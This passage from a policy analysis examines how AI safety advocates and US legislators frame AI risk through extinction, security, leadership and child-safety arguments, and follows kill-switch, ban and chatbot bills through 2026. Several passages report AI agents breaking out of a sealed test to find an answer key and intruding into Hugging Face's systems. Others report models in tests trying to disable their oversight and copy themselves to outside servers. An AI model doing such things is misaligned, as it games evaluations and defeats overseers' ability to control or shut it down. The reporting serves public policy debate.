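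Talk of extinction also invites ridicule, and a legislator has more to lose from ridicule than an advocate does. Opponents can accuse her of mistaking science fiction for a policy problem. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a press report from 2024, describes how IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others argued that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Key lawmakers had already toned down their warnings.

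An advocate who argues from extinction also tends to end up asking for a ban, because a duty to report accidents within 15 days looks far too small if AI might kill everyone. A legislator who would have supported the reporting duty may then conclude that AI safety is only for people who want to stop AI. García Martínez's answer is that advocates should know in advance which parts of a proposal they can concede, but it is harder to concede anything after telling a legislator that everyone might die.

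### Ted Lieu and the AI Kill Switch Act

In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems, called for regulation, and signed that year's statement on extinction risk. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed such a statement when ControlAI began its campaign. By 2024, he and others in Congress had grown more skeptical. Lieu doubted that fear of frontier models was enough to justify a law and wanted to know which harm it would prevent.

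In July 2026 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve the records. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists possible triggers for such an order, including loss of control of a system, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Lieu had found definite harms of this kind missing two years earlier.

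Lieu seems to have changed his mind before he could have known what had happened in the Hugging Face incident. The text of his *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, and OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. The incident gave him a better argument for the bill and a reason to hurry. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), published in August, his main argument was the story of a model that broke out of a sealed test to look for the answer key. On 6 August he said that Congress should pass the bill that year.

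The sponsors and their allies hardly mentioned extinction. In the announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu spoke of systems that "go rogue" and cause catastrophic harm. Moran said that AI would keep advancing, "and it should", and called human control a matter of stewardship. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, argued that developers who can stop their systems will sell them more easily, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Only Connor Leahy of ControlAI brought up extinction. He praised the bill on national-security grounds and added that superintelligence would need more work.

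His reservation illustrates the argument about laws that miss the point. In the same announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, mentioned controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. A company can switch off its own machines, but it may not be able to reach a copy on someone else's. A legislator who is thinking of a malfunctioning product will be satisfied with an off switch, but one who has accepted ControlAI's full argument will ask whether the switch works against a system that expects someone to use it. That legislator may conclude that nobody should build such a system.

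### September 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September that they would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. Five days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years working first at OpenAI and then there. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build systems that improve themselves, as The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. His warning that AI could kill everyone spread rapidly. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed.

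Advocates had been telling legislators for years that people inside AI companies were frightened, and legislators then heard it directly from one of those people. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," the policy adviser Sam Silverman said in the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on television that "this is scary stuff". Their reaction supports García Martínez's view that legislators respond as much to who gives the warning as to its content.

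Coxon drew suspicion even though he was an insider. Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that support liberal causes and have some ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group for Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism".

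Trump replied on 14 September by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His "hoax" remark did bring ridicule from the president. It did not end the discussion in Congress, but it probably made it politically riskier for Republicans to use the word "extinction". It may have done less damage to the case for kill switches, because Trump had earlier said he favoured them.

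Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Companies would also have to pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval to release them. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Current employees of AI companies, including researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill.

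The bill follows closely from the reason its sponsors give, but it requires legislators to define something that does not exist yet. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Current systems do exceed most people at many mental tasks, so what the bill bans depends largely on whether "human cognitive ability" means some abilities or all of them. An accident-reporting bill avoids this difficulty because it can apply to any large developer, whatever its models can do.

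### What has become of the proposals

By early December 2026, neither the kill switch nor the ban had become law. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists kill switches among the leading ideas for the new Congress, along with federal safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Lawmakers had not agreed on which of these would go into a final bill. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce theirs if it did not pass first. Sanders said he would reintroduce his. The companies' calls for a slower pace had led to a voluntary agreement with Trump, mostly on internal and external audits.

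Proposals have a better chance of becoming law if some Republicans can support them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. They need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs of majorities that large for kill switches, though he is less sure of them than of support for stopping Chinese theft of American models.

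The Associated Press also quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March legislative framework. That framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not loss of control. By contrast, a new group called Irreplaceable is running a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

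### Is it insincere to pick the reason that tests best?

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, told readers to expect a flood of messages about jobs and children. His complaint implies that the campaigners are insincere, and that they raise these issues because their real worry, extinction, persuades few people while jobs and children persuade more.

Advocates who test a message may still believe it. One person can think that AI threatens jobs and children and also that it might kill everyone. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and spoke about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being. He said he was even more worried about the future of the human race. He relied on Hinton and other experts for that claim because he did not consider himself one, as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports. He was arguing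 about jobs and corporate power long before superintelligence became an issue in Congress, so it would be odd to accuse him of borrowing those arguments.

The charge is stronger when the stated reason is not one of the advocate's real reasons. Suppose someone asks for audits of frontier models because chatbots harm teenagers, and the companies respond with parental controls that work. An advocate who cared mainly about teenagers would be mostly satisfied, but one who cared only about extinction would return with another argument for the same audits, and the legislator would have good reason to feel used. Opponents could also easily defeat the bill by solving the problem the advocate chose to talk about.

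ControlAI passes this test when it stays out of campaigns against data centres, even though joining them might bring it allies. García Martínez is also less rigid than her rule about consistency suggests. She picks examples to suit the listener, and she asks Labour members to keep their party's promise on regulation and Conservatives to hold the government to it, but her account of the problem and her request stay the same. An advocate who opens with cyber-attacks could meet that standard too, if she really is worried about them and answers honestly when a legislator asks what worries her most.

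## Why did advocates start speaking of security, reliability and American leadership?

ControlAI gives every office the same account of the problem, but other groups changed their vocabulary around the start of Trump's second term, when "safety" became an awkward word in Washington. Governments were renaming their AI agencies at about the same time, and the official documents show fairly precisely which concerns the new vocabulary still covered and which it left out.

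### The institutes and the Action Plan

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 11 February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a team on criminal misuse, to be run with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

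Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new name mainly served to inform the public, and perhaps Washington, of work the staff were already doing.

The American change went further than the British one, which had narrowed the institute's list of risks, because the American institute also took on the job of helping the country's companies compete. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would be industry's main contact in government and would test models under voluntary agreements,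 with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, resist burdensome foreign regulation and work for "US dominance" of international standards.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, treats AI as a contest for global dominance and recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. But it also assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and it recommends research on how models work inside and how to control them. It justifies this research on grounds of reliability, because the armed forces can't depend on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Safety researchers had asked for much of this research for years, for other reasons.

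### What advocates wrote before and after

In 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise a letter from more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities asking Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The group's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* described the aim as continuing "responsible AI efforts" while other countries set up safety institutes. In June 2025 the group welcomed the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, praising "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saying that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". Carson still wanted Congress to give the office enough money and authority, so the request had hardly changed,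 but the language had shifted from "responsible" to "security" and "U.S. leadership".

The leadership argument predated the renaming, though. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* reproduced a letter in which more than 45 organisations warned that without such an institute "the US risks ceding leadership to other countries". The Center for AI Policy, whose director had gone to Washington to explain superintelligence, also adapted before the renaming. In December 2024, a month after Trump's election, it praised a bill on catastrophic AI risks led by the Republican senator Mitt Romney for providing "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". It also said it looked forward to working with David Sacks and the Trump administration.

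Legislators rewrote their bills in the same way. A Senate bill from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. According to Briefly's *Tech bills of the week* (2026), the version they reintroduced in 2026 draws on the Action Plan and would write CAISI into law and create voluntary standards.

Part of this change was unavoidable because an office the groups lobbied for had a new name. The rest was a choice about how to address the people who now ran the government, and the groups seem to have made it soon after the election.

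### What the change gains

Security language gets Republicans who work on defence and intelligence to listen to advocates. In June 2025 two Republican chairmen, Darin LaHood of an intelligence subcommittee and John Moolenaar of the House committee on China, joined two Democrats in introducing the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The bill would direct the National Security Agency to write a guide to protecting American AI from foreign adversaries (Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025).

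This language also attracts groups that would not normally endorse the same bill. The sponsors of the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act include the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks. The supporters listed by George Whitesides's office include Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, as well as Google, a software trade association and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The list doesn't show how much the wording mattered, since Google and a safety group may both support a bill because it requires little of Google.

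Weapons and hacking are also easier to legislate about than superintelligence. Governments already restrict pathogens and nuclear designs, employ scientists who understand them, and keep secrets that a company would need to test its own model properly. A legislator can therefore support testing without deciding whether AI might one day escape control. The Seismic test, in which weapons messages did best among Trump voters, suggests that some Republicans would find support for testing easy to explain to their constituents.

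### Three bills and a caucus

The most ambitious attempt was a Senate bill under negotiation between the Republican leader John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. The negotiators had not released a text by mid-September 2026, so its contents are known only from anonymous aides and lobbyists. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a duty of care, which would legally require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was meeting the duty and send government auditors to test its products.

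Other Reuters reporting, summarised by the Saudi newspaper Okaz, shows that the draft closely follows the security argument. The bill covers risks such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons and advanced cyber-attacks. Some lawmakers wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the strongest models for these abilities before wide release. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

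Even while discussing a measure as strong as a power to block releases, the Senate's Republican leader promised that it would not harm "our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". The talks then stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said that he was "frustrated" and that the committee could now vote only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, was outside the negotiations and published her own framework on "catastrophic" risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In November Cruz spoke instead of finding common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

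The Stop Rogue AI Act has a more alarming name but would require less. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September, citing the Hugging Face incident. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision. In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), published by Gottheimer's office, the sponsors complain that most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems or who built them. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, publish guidance on how to find agents, verify their makers and monitor what they do.

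The guidance would help a company in Hugging Face's position notice an intruder. It is for organisations that have agents on their networks, so it would have little effect on how a developer like OpenAI tests and contains its agents. Like the kill-switch bill, this bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, and WLRN noted that the House had only one more working week before the election.

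Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act shows that the word "security" does not attract Republicans by itself. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) lists the bill's sponsors as Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, all Democrats. They introduced it in a Republican-controlled Senate during the September alarm over rogue agents. Like the other proposals, it had not become law by early December.

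By November the word "safety" was back in use, and a group of House members had launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues put its membership at more than two dozen. The members want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and they plan to help write bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they intend to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators that can't pass a bill or compel a company to testify. But this one gives Republicans a place to work on AI safety, and it may be useful after the next incident, when colleagues will want a quick explanation from someone they trust.

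### The same words on the other side

Industry's allies use "leadership" to argue for fewer rules, in language that Carson could also have used. Leading the Future (2025), the super PAC that opposes most state AI laws, opened its midterm advertising in December 2025 by promising to support candidates who "champion American leadership in artificial intelligence". It also asked for a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework".

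The demand for a consistent framework rests on what the industry calls the patchwork problem. A company trains one model and offers it in every state. If each state writes its own definitions, deadlines and tests, the company must satisfy all of them, and in practice the strictest large state sets the rules for the whole country. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer lawyers, while Chinese firms face no such burden. Those who make this argument conclude that Congress should override the states.

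How much of a problem differing state laws create depends on the rule. California and New York set different deadlines for incident reports, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. Fifty conflicting definitions of a dangerous model would be a real problem. The argument also gives Congress a reason to write one national rule, but it doesn't establish how strict that rule should be. In September Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On that view, the dispute is about how strong the federal standard should be.

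Opponents of preemption have also challenged the claim about competition. In a November 2025 letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), they wrote that supporters of a ban on state AI laws get the trade-off "exactly backwards". The signatories argued that clear rules give people the confidence to use AI, and that states are closest to the communities that AI already harms.

Speaker Johnson has appealed to American leadership both to justify work on AI policy and to oppose a moratorium. In December 2024 he said that he and Hakeem Jeffries had set up a House task force on AI "to ensure America continues leading in this strategic arena", according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Jeffries's office. In September 2026 he said that legislation could not be rushed. Two days later he told reporters that the companies could slow down by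 themselves if they wanted to, but that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China", as reported in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Johnson's argument is a serious objection to the pause that Sanders and Casar had just proposed, but a much weaker one to guidance on AI agents or to Thune's draft, neither of which would stop development. The case against haste is stronger, since legislators who wrote a law within a week of a viral resignation could easily define the wrong thing. But Thune and Klobuchar had been working on versions of their bill for almost three years.

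### Which rules a leadership argument supports

Leadership means being ahead of other countries, so the argument helps the case for a rule that delays American firms only slightly or delays Chinese firms more. The table applies this to five kinds of rule. Its entries are inferences from the arguments above, and a lobbyist could add to either column.

| Rule | Leadership argument for it | Leadership argument against it |
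|---|---|---|
| Protect models from theft and restrict chip exports | Theft and smuggling shorten the American lead. | American firms lose foreign sales. |
| Test models for help with weapons and hacking | Washington learns first what an enemy could do with a model. | Testing delays releases. |
| Report serious incidents | The government can warn other American firms. | Published reports may show rivals where systems are weak. |
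| Prevent bias and consumer fraud | People adopt products they trust. | The rule adds cost with no clear security benefit. |
| Pause or ban development | Very little, unless China stops too. | China catches up. |

One test of this is the American Leadership in AI Act, which Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in April 2026. Lieu's office (2026) described it as more than 20 bipartisan proposals on standards, research, education, government use of AI and AI-enabled crime. Its standards for AI companies are voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it as a way to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI". According to MacKenzie, Carson then had to add that the act did not justify preempting state laws.

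Thune's draft used the same language about the race but would have given the government power to block a model. The difference probably lies in the danger each bill names. A general wish for America to lead can justify research money and shared standards, while advocates who want binding rules need to name a particular threat, such as a model helping someone build a nuclear weapon. For them, talk of leadership can at best reassure a legislator that the rules won't cost too much.

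### What security language leaves out

Critics of the new vocabulary object that it drops harms that don't look like attacks. They are right about bias. The British government explicitly excluded it, although Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with it elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Lutnick offered no such assurance. The British list still includes consumer harms that count as crimes, such as fraud, but neither institute's list includes others, such as unfair loan decisions made by software.

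Security agencies also work in private. AI Now (2025), a research institute that criticises the AI industry, objected to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence laboratory and warned that cyber vulnerabilities in frontier models can themselves threaten national security. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, said she wanted AI safety handled in the Commerce Department, in public view, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus".

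For people who fear extinction, the more important omission from Lutnick's list is loss of control. His statement refers to "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. The word "demonstrable" also makes loss of control harder to include, since in June 2025 nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped and done serious damage.

Kyle answered this objection ten days after the renaming, in a statement to the Commons reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He took the point from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and called the institute critical to dealing with such risks.

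In Congress, too, some members have included loss of control in security bills. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for it. In the summer of 2026 George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the announcement from Whitesides's office, cites the Hugging Face break-in. A bill's sponsor could now speak openly of "superintelligent" AI and still have a Republican co-sponsor. It is hard to credit the vocabulary of 2025 for this change, because by then there was an incident to cite.

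### Does race language speed up development?

The other common objection is that legislators who accept that America must stay ahead in the race have a reason to vote for cheaper power, faster permits and lighter rules for the companies building the systems that advocates fear. Chinese officials can also use the same speeches to ask for more money. Carvao (2025) argued that renaming the American institute was "no accident" and put innovation, speed and global competitiveness above long-term risk.

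This is plausible but hard to test. The companies were already competing before any safety group mentioned China, and Schiff found that both parties were already talking about a race. A few non-profits repeating this talk probably add little to it. These groups can also reply that others will make the argument anyway, and that it is better for a senator to hear that a stolen or uncontrollable model is no use to the country that built it.

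The effect on the advocates seems more serious. A group that has told Republican offices for a year that its rules will help America win has accepted that rules should be judged by whether they do. If it later concludes that development must slow down, those offices will remember the earlier argument and can give Johnson's answer. Groups that want only testing, secure models and incident reports may never face this problem. For a group that privately hopes for a pause, making that argument is close to the insincerity that ControlAI warns against.

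## How do child-safety arguments affect bills on advanced AI?

Child-safety arguments mostly concern chatbots that anyone can already use, whereas security arguments concern the models that safety groups want to regulate. But arguments about children win over Republicans and Democrats more easily than arguments about extinction or security, so safety groups have tried to use them to pass rules on frontier developers as well. Some groups put child safety and frontier AI into one bill, and others promote separate bills with many of the same supporters.

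### Why child safety appeals to both parties

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create AI characters and talk to them. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after confiding in ChatGPT. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged chatbot harm, many of them involving children. Setzer's family settled with Character.AI in January 2026, and the Raines were still suing OpenAI that September. No court had decided whether a chatbot caused either death, so careful advocates present this as the families' allegation.

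Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, testified that her son "spent his last months being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", the education news site K-12 Dive reported. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Adam's father, Matthew, told senators in September 2025 that a chatbot had encouraged his son to take his own life.

Parents are hard witnesses to attack. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Ted Cruz and David Sacks could question who was backing him, but few politicians would question a bereaved mother that way, even if she had sued an AI company. Legislators can also understand her loss without knowing how a language model works.

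Many legislators also regret having trusted social media companies. "I'm done with 'trust us'," the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told colleagues before a vote on chatbots, according to his office. Adam Billen of Encode drew the same lesson from social media when he backed a Republican's bill in Utah. Child safety also gives conservatives who generally dislike regulation a reason to support some of it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, told Woolf that she wanted her state to keep its light touch on AI, but it was important "we don't beta-test on our kids".

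### The GUARD Act

Blumenthal was speaking about the GUARD Act, which he and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced on 28 October 2025. By May 2026 it had 20 sponsors, seven Republicans and 13 Democrats, from Tom Cotton and Mike Lee on the right to Chris Murphy and Peter Welch on the left. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. In *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), Hawley's office reported that parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. Hawley complained in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

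The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, for example by showing affection or by posing as a sentient being or a fictional character. The bill would also make it a crime to offer the public any chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide, self-harm or violence, with fines of up to $250,000 for each offence. Every chatbot would have to tell users that it is not human, and none could pose as a therapist, doctor or lawyer. States could keep any law that protects users at least as well.

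Most of the objections concern age checks, which companies need in order to keep children off a product. The original bill covered every chatbot and would have required companies to freeze all existing accounts until the owners proved their age. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* quoted a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that a company could then link each conversation to a verified identity. The article also pointed out that AU10TIX, an identity-checking firm whose customers include TikTok and Uber, had left personal information exposed for more than a year.

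The committee addressed some of these objections by requiring accounts and age checks only for AI companions. A company could rely on age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system, and could not sell the data or keep it longer than reasonably necessary. But asking users to type in a birth date would not be enough, so adults who want an AI companion would still have to prove their age.

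The line between a companion and an ordinary assistant is also unclear. A general chatbot that remembers someone's troubles and answers warmly might count as simulating a relationship, so a cautious company might check every user's age. Raine had confided in ChatGPT, a general assistant, so it is uncertain whether the ban on companions would have applied to him, although the criminal provisions cover all chatbots. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, rejects age checks and blanket bans as failed ideas borrowed from social media law, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

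The bill went on the Senate's calendar on 11 May but does not seem to have had a floor vote. Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a competing chatbot bill in June, and Democrat Andy Kim and Republican Jon Husted introduced another in July. In August a Senate committee advanced four more proposals on children's online safety, some about chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless".

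By mid-November senators were trying to get child-safety measures into the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes a measure from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. The GUARD Act is not among the measures she names. Almost every senator wants to protect children from chatbots, which has probably made it easier to write a new bill than to pass an existing one.

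### Utah's HB 286

In early 2026, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah proposed bills that covered both catastrophic harm and harm to children, as Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported. Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed the best-known of these, Utah's HB 286. Encode and the Secure AI Project, a group that works on laws against severe harm from AI, supported the bill.

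The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, by helping with weapons, by committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. A child safety risk is the risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe distress if a human did it.

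Large frontier developers would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, if they ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use, a plan for protecting children. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and employees who raised concerns would have gained legal protection. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

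HB 286 would have required developers to report to the state, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they used only inside the company. This duty went well beyond what an argument about children could justify, because children don't talk to those models. ControlAI objects that legislators who hear only about chatbots will regulate only finished products, but HB 286 shows that this is not inevitable.

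Fiefia also linked child safety to the risks of advanced AI in his speech to the House. He told the story of a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine, and blamed the company for rushing out its chatbot to beat a competitor and ignoring its own safety procedures. If that allegation is true, the same carelessness could one day release a model that helps someone make a weapon. This is an honest link, and a better one than simply mentioning the two subjects together, as the supporters' polling did. In Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, they cited a survey in which 90 per cent of Utah voters wanted AI developers to "manage critical risks and protect children". Because the question combined the two, the result can't show which of them voters cared about.

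### The White House's opposition

A Utah House committee unanimously supported HB 286, according to Utah News Dispatch. On 12 February the White House sent the state Senate's Republican leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reason. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would satisfy them. Days after the memo, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

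The bill's supporters had reason to expect better from the White House. The 2025 moratorium deal had included a carve-out for child safety, and Trump's December order against state AI laws asked Congress to leave state child-safety protections alone. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states pointed to that carve-out in a 3 March letter to Trump. But the order only asked Congress not to preempt those protections, and the White House still lobbied against the bill.

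The administration probably objected to HB 286's rules on frontier developers, though the memo itself doesn't make this clear. Axios noted that the bill resembled California's law, which Sacks had criticised. A separate Utah bill on companion chatbots was still advancing after the memo arrived, which supports this reading, but that bill also failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation put the child safety plan first when it described HB 286, but the White House evidently did not treat it as a bill about children.

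Tennessee's sponsors negotiated with the White House instead. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed their combined bill and that the text included its comments. The amendments limited the bill to the largest companies, narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk and strengthened some protections for children. StateScoop could not establish which changes came from the White House (*AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*). Fifteen Republicans and one Democrat sponsored the bill, which passed the Tennessee House on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). It went no further, although the White House had apparently stopped objecting.

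### Bills that passed

Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* tracks state bills on the subject, and other policy groups and law firms have tracked frontier AI laws. The table combines their records for seven states.

| State | What legislators tried | Rules on chatbots | Rules on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Separate bills | Enacted 2025 | Enacted September 2025 |
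| New York | Separate bills | Enacted 2025 | Enacted December 2025 |
| Illinois | A combined bill, then one on frontier developers alone | None by June 2026 | Enacted July 2026 |
| Connecticut | One broad AI bill | Passed 2026 | Passed 2026; includes a channel for employees to report risks anonymously |
| Nebraska | A combined bill, which failed | Enacted 2026, inside another bill | None |
| Tennessee | A combined bill, which failed | Enacted 2026; only bars chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals | None |
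| Utah | A combined bill and a chatbot bill, which both failed | None in 2026 | None |

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws without adding child-safety provisions. The Illinois House voted unanimously for the state's frontier bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), while the combined bill had been in a subcommittee since February. All three states have Democratic governors, so their experience may not tell us much about Utah or Tennessee, where child-safety arguments did at least help a frontier bill win a unanimous committee vote and pass one chamber. It is hard to say whether a bill only about weapons and loss of control would have got that far.

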